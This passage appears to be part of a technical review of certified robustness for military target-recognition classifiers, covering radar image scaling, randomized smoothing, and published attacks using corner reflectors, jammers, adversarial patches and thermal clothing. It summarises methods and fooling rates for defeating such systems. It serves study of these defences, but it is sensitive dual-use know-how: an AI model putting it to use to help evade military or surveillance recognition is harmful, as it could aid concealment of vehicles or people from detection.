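Developers have a separate reason to avoid this scaling. Kreucher trained more than thirty networks on simulated radar images, tested them on measured ones and compared six kinds of preprocessing. Plain scaling generally did worse than methods designed for radar, because a few very bright pixels had too much influence on the weights.

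### Temperature, gain and exposure

A thermal camera usually presents its image in 256 grey levels, and the temperature difference between adjacent levels depends on the range they cover. Suppose the camera maps apparent temperature (the temperature at which an ideal radiator would look equally bright) linearly onto the levels, and its sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 °C. The noise figure is a round number chosen for illustration.

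| Temperature range in the image | One grey level | L∞ radius of 8/255 | Sensor noise in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 0.04 °C | 0.3 °C | 1.3 |
| 40 °C | 0.16 °C | 1.3 °C | 0.3 |
| 100 °C | 0.39 °C | 3.1 °C | 0.1 |

The same certificate covers ten times as much warming in the last row as in the first. With the narrow range, sensor noise alone changes more than half of the pixels by over one grey level between consecutive frames, so a certificate with a radius of 1/255 would not cover the next frame even if the scene had not changed.

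Most thermal cameras also adjust the range automatically, so a pixel's value depends on the rest of the scene. In a simple version of this automatic gain control, the coldest point in view becomes 0 and the hottest becomes 1. If the scene runs from 10 to 30 °C, a vehicle panel at 25 °C has a pixel value of 0.75. If a fire at 110 °C comes into view, the range widens to span 100 °C and the panel's value drops to 0.15, although its temperature hasn't changed. That drop of 0.6 is about twenty times the 8/255 radius. The fire does not have to appear in the image chip, because the camera sets its gain from the whole frame.

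Gain control can also hide a real change. If everything in the scene warms by 5 °C, the simple version outputs the same image. More elaborate versions assign grey levels according to how many pixels have each temperature, so a step of one grey level can represent different numbers of degrees within the same image. An evaluator therefore needs the gain settings for that frame, as well as the certified radius, to state a thermal certificate in degrees.

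Exposure does the same for visible-light cameras. Doerry notes that one f-stop, the photographer's unit of aperture, halves the light. If pixel values are proportional to light, a pixel at 0.8 falls to 0.4. Ordinary image files compress the scale, roughly by raising the light to the power 1/2.2, so the pixel falls from 0.8 to only 0.58, a drop of 55 grey levels. In such a file, an L∞ radius of 8/255 covers a loss of only about 8% of the pixel's light, or an eighth of a stop.

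Automatic exposure can correct for an even dimming of the scene, but it can't fully correct for a cloud covering the sun, because sunlit surfaces lose much more light than surfaces already in shade. As the sun moves, shadow edges also cross the vehicle and darken a strip of bright pixels. These changes happen without an opponent, and many of them exceed the radii at which verifiers have certified photographs.

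The sensor's bit depth matters less than one might expect, because the smallest step in an image file has no fixed relation to the smallest change in the physical scene. Many optical satellite sensors record 256 intensity levels, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Radar Image Properties*, so the smallest change their images can contain is 1/255 of the full intensity range.

### Small changes everywhere and large changes in one place

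If *k* pixels each change by an amount *a*, the change has an L∞ size of *a* and an L2 size of *a*√*k*. The sizes below are for a 128 × 128 chip with values from 0 to 1, where a full change means going from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

| Change | L∞ size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 1/255 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
| One pixel changes fully | 1 | 1 |
| One bright pixel moves to the next position on a dark background | 1 | 1.41 |
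| A block of 4 × 4 pixels changes fully | 1 | 4 |
| 1% of the pixels (164) change fully | 1 | 12.8 |

The first row shows the farthest corner of the L∞ box of radius 1/255, where every pixel in the chip has changed by one grey level. The L2 size of this change is about half that of a full-range change to a single pixel. Spreading a change of fixed depth from one pixel to all 16,384 multiplies its L2 size by 128, while deepening it from one grey level to the full range multiplies it by 255. Faint changes therefore fit within a small L2 ball even when they cover the whole image.

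An L2 radius of 0.5 limits the total change to the chip, which an opponent can distribute among pixels in different ways. With D at 30 dB, one pixel can change by 15 dB, sixteen pixels by 3.75 dB each, 164 pixels by 1.2 dB each, or every pixel in the chip by 0.12 dB. An L∞ radius of 0.01 allows any number of pixels to change by up to 0.3 dB each.

Certificates for one norm also convert poorly into certificates for the other. A certified L2 radius just above 0.50 covers the entire L∞ box of 1/255, but certifying that box guarantees an L2 radius of only 1/255, because changing a single pixel by more than one grey level takes the image outside the box.

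A strong metal reflector concentrates its change in a small area, usually several neighbouring pixels. The brightest pixel in Doerry's image is 61 dB above the median ground pixel, about twice the 30 dB scale, and preprocessing with that scale would clip it to 1. A patch in a camera image is also concentrated, but typically covers many more pixels.

Using randomized smoothing to certify a large enough radius would require noise that hides almost all of the vehicle. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Covering a full change to 1% of the pixels would therefore require a σ of at least 3.4, more than three times the entire range from black to white. Brignac and colleagues' smoothed classifier had already lost most of its accuracy at σ = 0.01.

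Many harmless changes are concentrated too. Cutting a chip one pixel off centre moves all the vehicle's bright scatterers, and moving even one of them by one pixel produces the distance of 1.41 in the table. Kreucher trains for such variation by randomly shifting the chips by up to 10% of their width and sometimes swapping the brightest pixels with their neighbours. This teaches the network to tolerate likely shifts but doesn't guarantee that any particular shift will leave its classification unchanged.

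### Where in the chain the ball is placed

Bright spots cause difficulty partly because the evaluator draws the ball around the final chip. A radar image passes through at least four stages: the raw signal, the complex image, the logarithm of its magnitude, and the normalized chip. An opponent can seldom edit the normalized chip because, as *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) notes, it is hard to break into the radar system. An evaluator could draw the ball at an earlier stage, which would then contain a different set of changes.

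Each pixel in the complex image has an amplitude and a phase, and a new echo adds to the old one according to their relative phase. If the new echo has a tenth of the old one's amplitude, the pixel brightens by 0.8 dB when the two are in phase and dims by 0.9 dB when they are opposed. If the amplitudes are equal, the pixel brightens by 6 dB or vanishes. A ball of fixed radius in the complex image therefore allows only small decibel changes to bright pixels but unlimited changes to dark ones.

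An L∞ ball drawn after the logarithm allows every pixel the same change in decibels, but the physical size of that change depends on the pixel's brightness. Radar engineers express echo strength as a radar cross section, measured in square metres. In Doerry's image, the brightest pixel has a cross section of at least 264 square metres and the median ground pixel about 0.0002. A rise of 0.3 dB adds about 19 square metres to the first and 0.000014 to the second, so the physical changes differ by a factor of more than a million.

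When the ball is moved to the raw signal, a change concentrated in one spot of the image is spread across the signal. This is because a point scatterer contributes to every pulse and every frequency, with equal strength in the simplest case, and only the phase of its contribution varies. Image formation aligns these phases and gathers the whole contribution into one spot.

In an idealized radar, image formation is a Fourier transform from 128 × 128 signal samples to 128 × 128 pixels, scaled to preserve L2 length. If ground clutter has a typical strength of 1 in both the samples and the pixels, a scatterer that adds 0.1 to each sample produces a pixel of strength 0.1 × 128 = 12.8, which is 22 dB above the clutter. An L∞ ball of radius 0.1 around the raw signal is large enough to include this scatterer, but an L∞ ball around the complex image would need a radius of 12.8. An L2 ball would need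 a radius of 12.8 in both cases.

This suggests that an L∞ certificate on the raw signal could cover at least some added scatterers, though it would also cover many signal changes that no object could cause. Such a certificate would be harder to prove, because the verifier's bounds would have to pass through image formation, the magnitude and the logarithm before they reached the network. Image formation is linear and adds little difficulty, but the logarithm of a pixel that may fall to zero has no lower bound, so the preprocessing would have to impose a floor.

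Normalization, the last stage, can make an apparently safe choice of ball unsuitable. With fixed constants μ and D, it only changes the units. If the software instead scales each chip by its own brightest pixel, one strong reflector changes every pixel, much as the fire did in the thermal image. Another of Kreucher's methods keeps the 400 brightest pixels, sorts them into six levels and sets the rest to zero. If the levels are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, neighbouring levels are more than 0.1 apart. The original chip is then the only image within an L∞ ball of radius 0.01 that the preprocessing could output, so a correct proof for that ball would give no information about robustness to changes at the sensor. A tiny change in an echo before the sorting step can move a pixel into the next level, which takes the chip outside the ball.

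### Two early experiments on the signal

A 2018 Lincoln Laboratory study by Goodwin and colleagues is an early example of perturbing the signal instead of the pixels. They simulated 715 targets in four shapes: cylinders, cones, cylinders with a domed end, and hourglasses. Each target appeared in 1,000 images with varying pose, flight path and background noise. The objects were one to four metres long, and half the samples had a ring-shaped feature such as a groove. The task was to name the shape regardless of size.

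The study compared a basic network with versions trained in several other ways. In adversarial training, an algorithm computed a small change to the received signal that would increase the network's error, formed an image from the altered signal, and gave the network that image with the correct label. Pose training made the network estimate the target's orientation as well as its shape. Similarity training encouraged the network to form similar representations of images showing targets of the same class with similar size and pose.

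The robustness score comes from attacking the trained networks with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest image change that alters a network's answer. The score is the L2 size of that change divided by the L2 size of the image, averaged over the test images.

| Training | Accuracy | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 89.6% ± 1.1 | 0.0201 ± 0.0011 |
| Pose | 89.9% ± 0.9 | 0.0209 ± 0.0006 |
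| Similarity | 92.1% ± 1.3 | 0.0204 ± 0.0008 |
| Pose and similarity | 91.2% ± 1.3 | 0.0204 ± 0.0018 |
| Adversarial | 87.1% ± 0.6 | 0.0213 ± 0.0011 |
| Adversarial and similarity | 88.9% ± 0.5 | 0.0224 ± 0.0026 |

A score of 0.02 means that a change with about 2% of the image's norm was enough to change the classifier's answer. Since most pixel values lay between −1 and 1 and D was 50, this corresponds to a typical change of at most about 1 dB per pixel, well below single-look speckle. The best training method raised the score by 11%, from 0.0201 to 0.0224, but the ± figures, presumably the spread over four data splits, are as large as that improvement. Adversarial training on its own also reduced accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

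These scores are upper limits on robustness, not certified radii, because DeepFool may miss a smaller perturbation that also causes a misclassification. Goodwin and colleagues also perturbed the signal in training but the image in testing, so the scores do not measure how much resistance the networks gained to changes in the signal.

They also noted that the algorithm's slight changes across the whole radar response might not match any one feature an opponent could add, such as a bolt, groove or antenna. Starting from the signal guarantees that an image has passed through the radar's processing, but not that any object could have produced the signal.

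Two years later, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to vehicles in *Advanced techniques for robust SAR ATR*, work connected with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Majumder (2024), one of the team, explains in *Adversarial ML Radar Literature* that they perturbed the finished images of MSTAR, but for CVDome, a set of simulated data on civilian vehicles, they perturbed the phase history (the raw record of pulses and frequencies) before forming the images.

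The study also examined phase errors, which can smear or defocus the image. They arise when the radar's timing or position estimate is slightly wrong. Inkawhich and colleagues report that adversarial training improved accuracy by up to 40% under phase noise and by up to 10% under extended operating conditions. Larger networks benefited more, and data in several polarizations (orientations of the radar wave) always helped.

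This is some of the better evidence that robustness to small, artificial changes is useful in practice, because phase errors and extended conditions are real problems, not attacks designed to fool a network. Both figures are best cases, however, and come from training rather than proofs. Phase errors also affect much of the image, which may be why training against faint, widespread changes helped. There is therefore little reason to expect the same benefit against a single bright reflector.

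In 2021 the same group turned to targets outside the known classes in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* (Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues). *FACTUAL* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) addresses the concern about realism more directly by training a classifier on simulated physical attacks as well as unaltered images. *ARMOR* (2026), which designs radar classifiers together with the hardware that runs them, still uses the older definition of robustness as accuracy under attacks within a norm ball around the image.

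## Radar reflectors and jamming

Metal corner reflectors are cheap and need no power. They add bright spots to a radar image, which is the kind of change that small norm balls cover worst. Much of the research on deceiving radar classifiers simulates these spots with the attributed scattering center model, which treats a scene as a set of separate scatterers and adds up their echoes.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, give the echo of one scatterer at frequency *f* and viewing angle φ. Leaving out one minor factor, it is

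E(f, φ) = A · (i f/f_c)^α · sinc[(2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ₀)] · exp[−i (4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)]

The amplitude A is the strength of the echo. The coordinates *x* and *y* give the scatterer's position, which sets the phase through the last factor. L is the scatterer's length and φ₀ its orientation. For a compact object such as a small corner, L is zero and the sinc factor (sin *u* divided by *u*) equals 1, so the echo is about equally strong along the radar's short arc. For a long edge or panel, the factor is close to 1 only when the radar faces it almost squarely, so the echo is strong only over a narrow range of angles.

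The exponent α depends on the scatterer's shape and describes how the echo changes with frequency around the radar's centre frequency f_c. It hardly matters for MSTAR, because the radar's bandwidth was only 6% of its centre frequency. Peng and colleagues found that changing α did not affect their attack's success.

Image formation concentrates the scatterer's contribution into one spot. A radar with bandwidth B cannot separate echoes less than c/2B apart, which is 0.25 metres for MSTAR, and the filter that suppresses ripples around bright points widens the spot to roughly 0.3 metres. An opponent can choose the spot's position and brightness, but the radar determines most of its shape. The opponent therefore controls only a few numbers, and adjusting them changes dozens of pixels together.

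Peng and colleagues measured the changes that their simulated scatterers made to chips of 88 × 88 pixels, with values from 0 to 1.

| Scatterers added | Pixels holding 99% of the energy | Share of the chip | Mean L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.6% | 2.87 |
| 2 | 79 | 1.0% | 3.28 |
| 3 | 96 | 1.2% | 3.58 |

For one scatterer, this means each of the 50 pixels typically changes by about 0.4. Spread evenly over the whole chip, the same total change would be less than one of 255 grey levels per pixel.

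### Scatterers chosen to fool a classifier

The Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA), by Peng and colleagues, starts with random scatterers and adjusts them step by step. It uses the network's gradients, which show how each scatterer parameter affects the error. The attacker needs the network's weights and the exact image the radar will produce.

Peng and colleagues tested the attack on eight networks, using 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight had classified correctly. The fooling rate, the share of these images that the attack caused a network to misclassify, averaged 53.7% with one scatterer, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. With one scatterer, it ranged from 39.5% to 67.3% across networks. An attacker without the network's weights would do much worse. Three scatterers computed for one network had an average fooling rate of 25.7% on another.

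Scatterer attacks also remain largely effective after image processing that removes most small perturbations. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, cut the success rate of a standard L∞ attack from 53.8% to 7.6%, but it cut the success rate of an attack with three scatterers only from 87.2% to 62.7%.

Peng and colleagues' retraining experiment gives the most useful result for judging certificates. They trained AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, in three ways: normally, against an L∞ attack that may change every pixel by up to 4/255, and against SMGAA scatterers. The table shows each version's accuracy.

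| Training | No attack | One scatterer | Two | Three | L∞ attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 39.6% | 17.6% | 8.1% | 41.9% |
| Against the L∞ attack | 96.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% | 10.9% | 86.5% |
| Against scatterers | 97.4% | 80.8% | 62.5% | 46.3% | 13.4% |

Training against the L∞ attack doubled accuracy under that attack but barely helped against scatterers. Training against scatterers helped much more with scatterers but left the network more fragile to small pixel changes than ordinary training did. Since accuracy under attack is an upper limit on certified accuracy, no verifier could certify the scatterer-trained network on more than 13.4% of these images at 4/255. A buyer who compared the two networks by certified accuracy could easily choose the L∞-trained one, even though reflectors fool it far more often.

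These figures come from one small network and one dataset, and a stronger scatterer attack might lower the 46.3%. Even so, the two kinds of robustness differ so much here that one is a poor predictor of the other.

SMGAA can also produce scatterers that nobody could build, because it may place them in the radar shadow, where there is almost no pulse to reflect. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* prevents this with the On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA), which adds a score that pulls each scatterer onto the vehicle's pixels. Scatterers attached to the hull would also move with the vehicle.

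The OTSA experiment used nine classifiers and 100 MSTAR images, ten from each class, that all nine had classified correctly. OTSA succeeded considerably more often than SMGAA. However, the researchers deleted any scatterer that was not on the vehicle before scoring either attack, which often removed part of SMGAA's attack. The test shows that an attacker can fool the networks using only scatterers on the vehicle, but it is a poor measure of which attack is stronger.

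Ruan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, class both attacks as pseudo-physical because they model scattering on the finished image rather than within the imaging process. For example, Peng and colleagues add the strength of the new echo to the strength already in the image, so a scatterer can only brighten a pixel. In a real radar, the two echoes combine as complex numbers and may partly cancel.

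Ruan and colleagues also report a simulation in which a classifier had to tell a T-72 from a BMP-2. Adding a plain corner reflector to the scene caused errors in 12.2% of cases, while changing the reflector's surface properties raised the error rate to as much as 85.6%. An ordinary reflector may therefore do little harm to a network that a purpose-designed one defeats.

### Reflectors seen from an unknown angle

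SMGAA and OTSA compute new scatterers for every image. A crew cannot rearrange its reflectors each time a radar passes, and usually won't know where the radar will be. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked for one fixed arrangement per vehicle that would work from all sides.

Their simulation is more detailed than the earlier ones. It follows the pulse through single, double and triple bounces between the plates of each reflector, calculates how the echo changes with the viewing angle, and passes the echo through a simulated radar. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, searches for the arrangement of reflectors that causes the most error over a sample of viewing angles. The researchers tested each arrangement on MSTAR images from the remaining angles.

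The next table gives average fooling rates over the ten vehicle classes for an attacker with full access to AConvNet.

| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the angle | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four, optimised | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimised | Nothing | 82.2% |
| One, optimised | Correct to within 45° | 47.3% |
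| One, optimised | Exact | 99.2% |

The 99.2% figure is the least informative because the researchers tested the reflector on the same images they had optimised it for. The difference between 7.4% and 69.1% is more important. Both arrangements use four reflectors facing four different ways, so bright spots alone do not explain it. This network would look fairly reliable in a test with randomly placed clutter, but an opponent with a copy of it could fool it more than two times in three. Certificates are attractive because a proof that covered every permitted arrangement would also cover the ones an opponent would choose.

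Access to the target network matters here too. Lemeire and colleagues found that arrangements computed for AConvNet fooled another network, AlexNet, on 76.9% of images, but arrangements computed for the other networks generally lost much of their effect when transferred.

The simulation omits echoes that bounce between a reflector and the hull, as well as cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so the researchers had to assume how bright a reflector would be compared with the vehicle. A crew would have to mount each reflector precisely, perhaps where it obstructs a hatch or a sensor. All the images of a class show one vehicle at one site, so the reflector arrangement may work less well once that vehicle moves to different ground.

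### Jamming and the missing flight tests

A jammer transmits its own signal. In *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues simulated a jammer that adds a specially modulated signal to the vehicle's echo before the radar forms the image. A search algorithm adjusts the strength and spread of the false signal, using the classifier's outputs but not its weights.

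The reported mean success rate on MSTAR is 90.88%. Results for six individual networks range from 71.31% to 99.39% and average 90.21%, a minor discrepancy with the reported mean. The best success rate against networks other than the one used in the search was 75.57%.

The algorithm runs separately for each image and may try many signals before choosing one. A jammer in the field would have to choose its signal before the radar had formed the image, and would rarely be able to see the classifier's output. But a jammer has more freedom than a reflector, because it can create false echoes where there is no object and spread them over much of the chip. A certificate for a few scatterers attached to the hull would not cover these false echoes.

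All these results come from simulation. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Lemeire and colleagues write that the literature contains no validated end-to-end flight implementation, meaning an experiment in which a radar flies past a real scene and records reflectors chosen to fool a classifier. Armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them.

A real reflector would almost certainly produce a bright spot. The reflection model that Lemeire and colleagues build on agreed closely with measurements when its developers published it in 1995. Whether a carefully optimised arrangement would keep its effect despite mounting errors, an imperfect flight path and echoes from the hull is much less certain, so the published fooling rates could be well above what an opponent would achieve. But the limits of norm-ball certificates do not depend on those rates, because even a reflector that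 does not fool the classifier takes the image outside a small ball.

### Randomized smoothing on MSTAR

Brignac and colleagues tested randomized smoothing against both SMGAA and OTSA. The table shows their accuracy figures for OTSA and the largest L2 radius each noise level could certify.

| Defence | No attack | One scatterer | Two | Three | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00% | 59.19% | 33.54% | 30.51% | – |
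| Noise of 0.002 | 99.45% | 62.91% | 33.82% | 27.64% | 0.0076 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 28.91% | 14.18% | 9.09% | 7.09% | 0.038 |
| Noise of 0.02 | 20.00% | 17.36% | 16.55% | 16.18% | 0.076 |
| Ten synthetic views | 94.72% | 90.90% | 88.00% | 85.63% | – |

Brignac and colleagues report no certified radii, so these radii are calculated from the upper limit of about 3.8 times the noise, which applies when 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class. If *n* copies all receive the same class, the lower limit for the probability of that class at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). Brignac and colleagues used only 100 copies to classify each image. With that number, the lower limit is 0.933, and the largest radius for noise of 0.002 drops to 0.003.

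A radius of 0.0076 allows a single pixel to change by just under two of 255 grey levels. The average SMGAA scatterer measured by Peng and colleagues makes a change with an L2 size nearly 400 times the radius, assuming that both groups scaled their pixels from 0 to 1. The weakest pixel attack in the experiment changes each pixel by 0.001, which gives an L2 size of 0.128 on a full 128 × 128 chip, about 17 times the radius. Certificates from this classifier would have covered none of the attacks that the researchers tried at full strength.

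Such faint noise also seems to change very few of the classifier's answers. Against one of the pixel attacks, the smoothed classifier was right on 63.45% of images with one noisy copy and 64.18% with 100. If the copies nearly always agree, most images would receive a certificate close to the maximum radius, but that maximum is too small to be useful.

Noise of 0.02 permits a radius ten times as large but makes the classifier much worse. Its accuracy stays between 16% and 21% with or without an attack, at most about twice the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. It probably assigns almost every image to one or two classes. Such a classifier is extremely stable and could receive the maximum radius on nearly every image, including those it gets wrong.

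The collapse at higher noise is not a fair measure of what smoothing could do on radar images, because Brignac and colleagues used a pretrained classifier and do not describe training it on noisy images, which smoothing usually requires. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images, and it still got 67% of ImageNet photographs right with noise of 0.25. Similar training would probably raise the radar results considerably, but certifying a change of 2.87 would still require noise of at least 0.75, three quarters of the range from black to white.

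Brignac and colleagues do not explain why accuracy on unaltered images rose from 90.00% to 99.45%. Noise that changes so few answers should have little effect on accuracy. The percentages also do not fit the 500 images they describe, because accuracy on 500 images can only change in steps of 0.2%. Most of the figures for the defences fit 550 images. The undefended figures under attack all fit 495, which is 90% of 550, so they may count only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

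If so, the two rows of the table have different denominators. With three scatterers, the undefended network would have classified 151 images correctly and the smoothed network 152. With one scatterer, the smoothed network would have led by 53 images, almost the same as its unexplained lead of 52 with no attack. This reading is based only on arithmetic, but it would mean that smoothing itself gave no protection against scatterers.

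Their own defence, semantic smoothing, did much better with its synthetic views of the vehicle. One network turns the chip into a rough three-dimensional description, a second step renders it from a new angle, and a diffusion model (a generator that starts with noise and removes it in stages) produces the final image. The classifier labels each synthetic view, and the majority label becomes the prediction. Against three OTSA scatterers, accuracy was 75.27% with one view and 85.63% with ten. Against one SMGAA scatterer, accuracy was 91.63% with ten views, compared with 53.94% for the undefended network.

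The attacks hardly affected this defence, and under one pixel attack its accuracy was 95.81%, slightly higher than with no attack. This would be expected if the generator discards changes designed for a different network. An opponent who knew about the generator could target it instead. If a reflector made it draw the wrong vehicle, all ten views would show that vehicle and the vote would be unanimous. Brignac and colleagues list such attacks, and tests of the generator's own robustness, as future work.

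Semantic smoothing also lacks a proof. When smoothing uses added noise, the certificate relies on the fact that changing the image by δ shifts every noisy copy by exactly δ. There is no comparable rule for how much a generator's output changes when its input changes, and the majority vote cannot carry a guarantee until someone proves one.

### What a proof about scatterers would have to cover

Instead of drawing a ball around the chip, an evaluator could try to prove that no permitted set of scatterers changes the class. Let x_c be the complex image, I(Θ) the complex image of scatterers with parameters Θ, and N the preprocessing that turns a complex image into a chip. The specification would be

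for all Θ in P: f(N(x_c + I(Θ))) = f(N(x_c))

where P is the set of scatterers that the opponent might use. Lemeire and colleagues state the attacker's goal in a similar form, as an arrangement that produces the wrong class from every viewing angle. The defender needs the reverse, the same class for every arrangement. For reflectors this is the right requirement, since a tank carrying them is still a tank (decoys need a different one).

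A proof of this kind could cover images that a norm-ball proof cannot. Peng and colleagues also ran an attack that could change the vehicle's pixels in any way up to an L2 size of 2.87, the average for one scatterer. It fooled AConvNet on 80.2% of the images, so no verifier could certify more than 19.8% of them at that radius. One scatterer fooled the same network on 60.4%, so a proof restricted to single scatterers could hold for up to 39.6%. With three scatterers the limit falls to 8.1%, and the developer would have to train the network against scatterers before a proof could cover many images.

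The full model has only seven parameters per scatterer, compared with 7,744 pixels in the chip, but verification is difficult because the bright spot moves. If a scatterer could be anywhere in a region of several pixels, simple interval bounds let every pixel in the region be bright at once, which no single scatterer could cause. The verifier therefore has to divide the possible positions into very small cells and check each one.

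Suppose a vehicle covers 600 pixels, and the verifier uses cells a tenth of a pixel wide, ten levels of strength and ten of phase. One compact scatterer then requires 600 × 100 × 10 × 10 = 6 million checks, or about 100 minutes at one millisecond each. Three scatterers require about 4 × 10¹⁹ checks, which would take more than a billion years. Branch and bound could use larger cells wherever the classifier has a wide margin, but it would have to eliminate nearly all of those checks to be practical.

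The proof would have to cover every possible phase of a reflector's echo, because nobody could predict the reflector's position accurately enough to know the phase. MSTAR's radar had a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, so moving a reflector 8 millimetres towards the radar shifts its echo by half a cycle and can turn a brighter pixel into a darker one.

A certificate would also have to cover the preprocessing. When Peng and colleagues let a single scatterer be slightly brighter than the brightest point of the vehicle, the attack's average fooling rate rose from 45.6% to 69.0%. They attribute this to software that scales each chip by its brightest pixel. Fixed scaling would remove this effect and make the certificate easier to prove.

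The evaluator must then decide what P contains. A proof for three scatterers of limited strength does not cover a fourth scatterer or a reflector that exceeds the strength limit. Peng and colleagues, Lemeire and colleagues, Brignac and colleagues, and the developers of OTSA do not attempt such a certificate. It would apply only to the scattering model, which omits echoes that bounce between the reflector and the hull, and those echoes could still change the classifier's answer.

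## Patches, paint and heat in infrared and visible-light images

Reflector attacks on radar classifiers have mainly been simulated, but researchers have put printed patches and thermal coverings on real cars and people and filmed them. A camera records an object's surface, which an opponent can cover with almost anything. Because a patch takes the image far outside the norm balls that verifiers can certify, researchers have developed separate certificates for patches, which apply to any change confined to a small area.

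Most of the published attacks target object detectors, networks that find and label objects in a large image in one step. The usual aim is to make the detector miss the object, in which case a separate classifier would never receive an image chip of it.

### Patches against aerial detectors

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) studied a military case, though only on a computer. They examined whether a patch could hide an aircraft on the ground from software that analyses drone footage. They optimised patches on 2,200 overhead images containing aircraft and tested them on 850 others, using the YOLOv2 detector. One pattern had to work on every type of aircraft and at every rotation. The team included researchers from the Dutch research organisation TNO and the Dutch Ministry of Defence.

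The table shows the detector's average precision, a score that combines how many aircraft it finds with how many false alarms it raises. Patch sizes are shares of the rectangle that encloses the aircraft.

| Patch | Random noise pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| 1%, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| 4%, next to the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The researchers counted the detector's findings in the unaltered images as correct, so the score without a patch is 100% by definition. The larger noise patch roughly halved the score just by hiding part of the aircraft. The small noise patch had little effect, so the optimised pattern itself explains most of the drop to 37.8%. Less colourful patches worked much less well, which would be a drawback for a crew that also wants to avoid being seen by people.

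Adhikari and colleagues never printed their patches, but they expected a printed one to work about as well. They also mention a study by Aurdal and colleagues in which patches made a classifier label military ships as civilian. Those patches caused misidentification in the strict sense, whereas hiding an aircraft causes a missed detection.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) physically tested adversarial patches with three civilian cars in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They filmed the cars from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector was YOLOv3, which they had retrained on overhead images of cars and had full access to when designing the patches. One design lay on the car's roof. The other lay on the ground around the car, so a driver could park inside it.

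The next table gives the average detection score with the patch, as a share of the score without it. Ranges cover tests in sun, in shade and with the car moving.

| Scene | Car | Patch on the roof | Patch around the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, 40 m | Grey | 25–34% | 43% |
| Side street, 40 m | White | 20–29% | 75% |
| Car park, 60 m | Grey | 51% | – |
| Car park, 60 m | White | 75% | – |
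| Car park, 60 m | Blue | 21% | – |

Whether the detector misses the car depends on its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a score that drops from 0.9 to 0.23 is a miss, but one that drops to 0.68 is still a detection. The detector would therefore usually have missed the white car in the side street but detected it in the car park.

The patch around the car worked better than the roof patch in simulation, where they cut scores by 81% and 71% respectively, but worse in the real scenes. A simulation can therefore give the wrong ranking of two attacks as well as the wrong strength for each.

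Random patterns also cut the scores by 22% to 51% in simulation. Du and colleagues did not film printed random patterns, so part of the physical effect may come from covering the roof with anything. For the white car in the car park, that could be the whole effect. The 5,783 frames with patches amount to less than four minutes of video at 25 frames per second and show three cars in two places, so the sample is also smaller than it seems.

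Later work has extended these attacks, but it is still unclear how well they work in the field. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, changed only the target's surroundings and report that the attack worked across several aerial detectors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) says physical attacks in aerial imagery are still relatively underexplored because most studies concern cameras on the ground.

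### Painting the whole vehicle

A pattern over the whole body of a vehicle works from more directions than a patch on the roof, which is useless against a camera that sees only the side. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues with the first physical camouflage of this kind, which they optimised with the help of a simulator. The review also describes attacks on vehicle detectors as highly relevant to military use.

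There is little evidence from real vehicles. Du and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier studies of cars had used simulators and, at most, toy cars. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) simulated views from 1,440 directions, combining eight elevation angles between 0° and 60° with every two degrees around the vehicle. Its physical test still used printed patterns on 1:24 scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) optimises a single pattern against several detectors and illustrates its physical effect with example images.

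A test on a scale model can show that printed colours still work when photographed with a real camera. It does not reproduce the mud, worn paint and distance involved in photographing a full-size military vehicle, so success rates on models probably overstate what an army would achieve.

### Patterns of heat

*AdvDyn* (2026) points out that colour patterns designed for ordinary cameras generally fail against thermal cameras. An opponent must therefore change the surface's temperature or how readily it radiates heat. Researchers have done this mostly on people. *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (2024) lists a 2021 attack that used small bulbs as heat sources. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes later designs that use insulating patches or wearable temperature-sensitive materials.

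In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that a misleading thermal pattern was more effective against a YOLOv3 pedestrian detector than hiding more of a person's heat. Clothing with an optimised pattern lowered the detector's average precision by 64.6%, compared with 28.3% for a random pattern and 22.8% for clothing that insulated the whole body.

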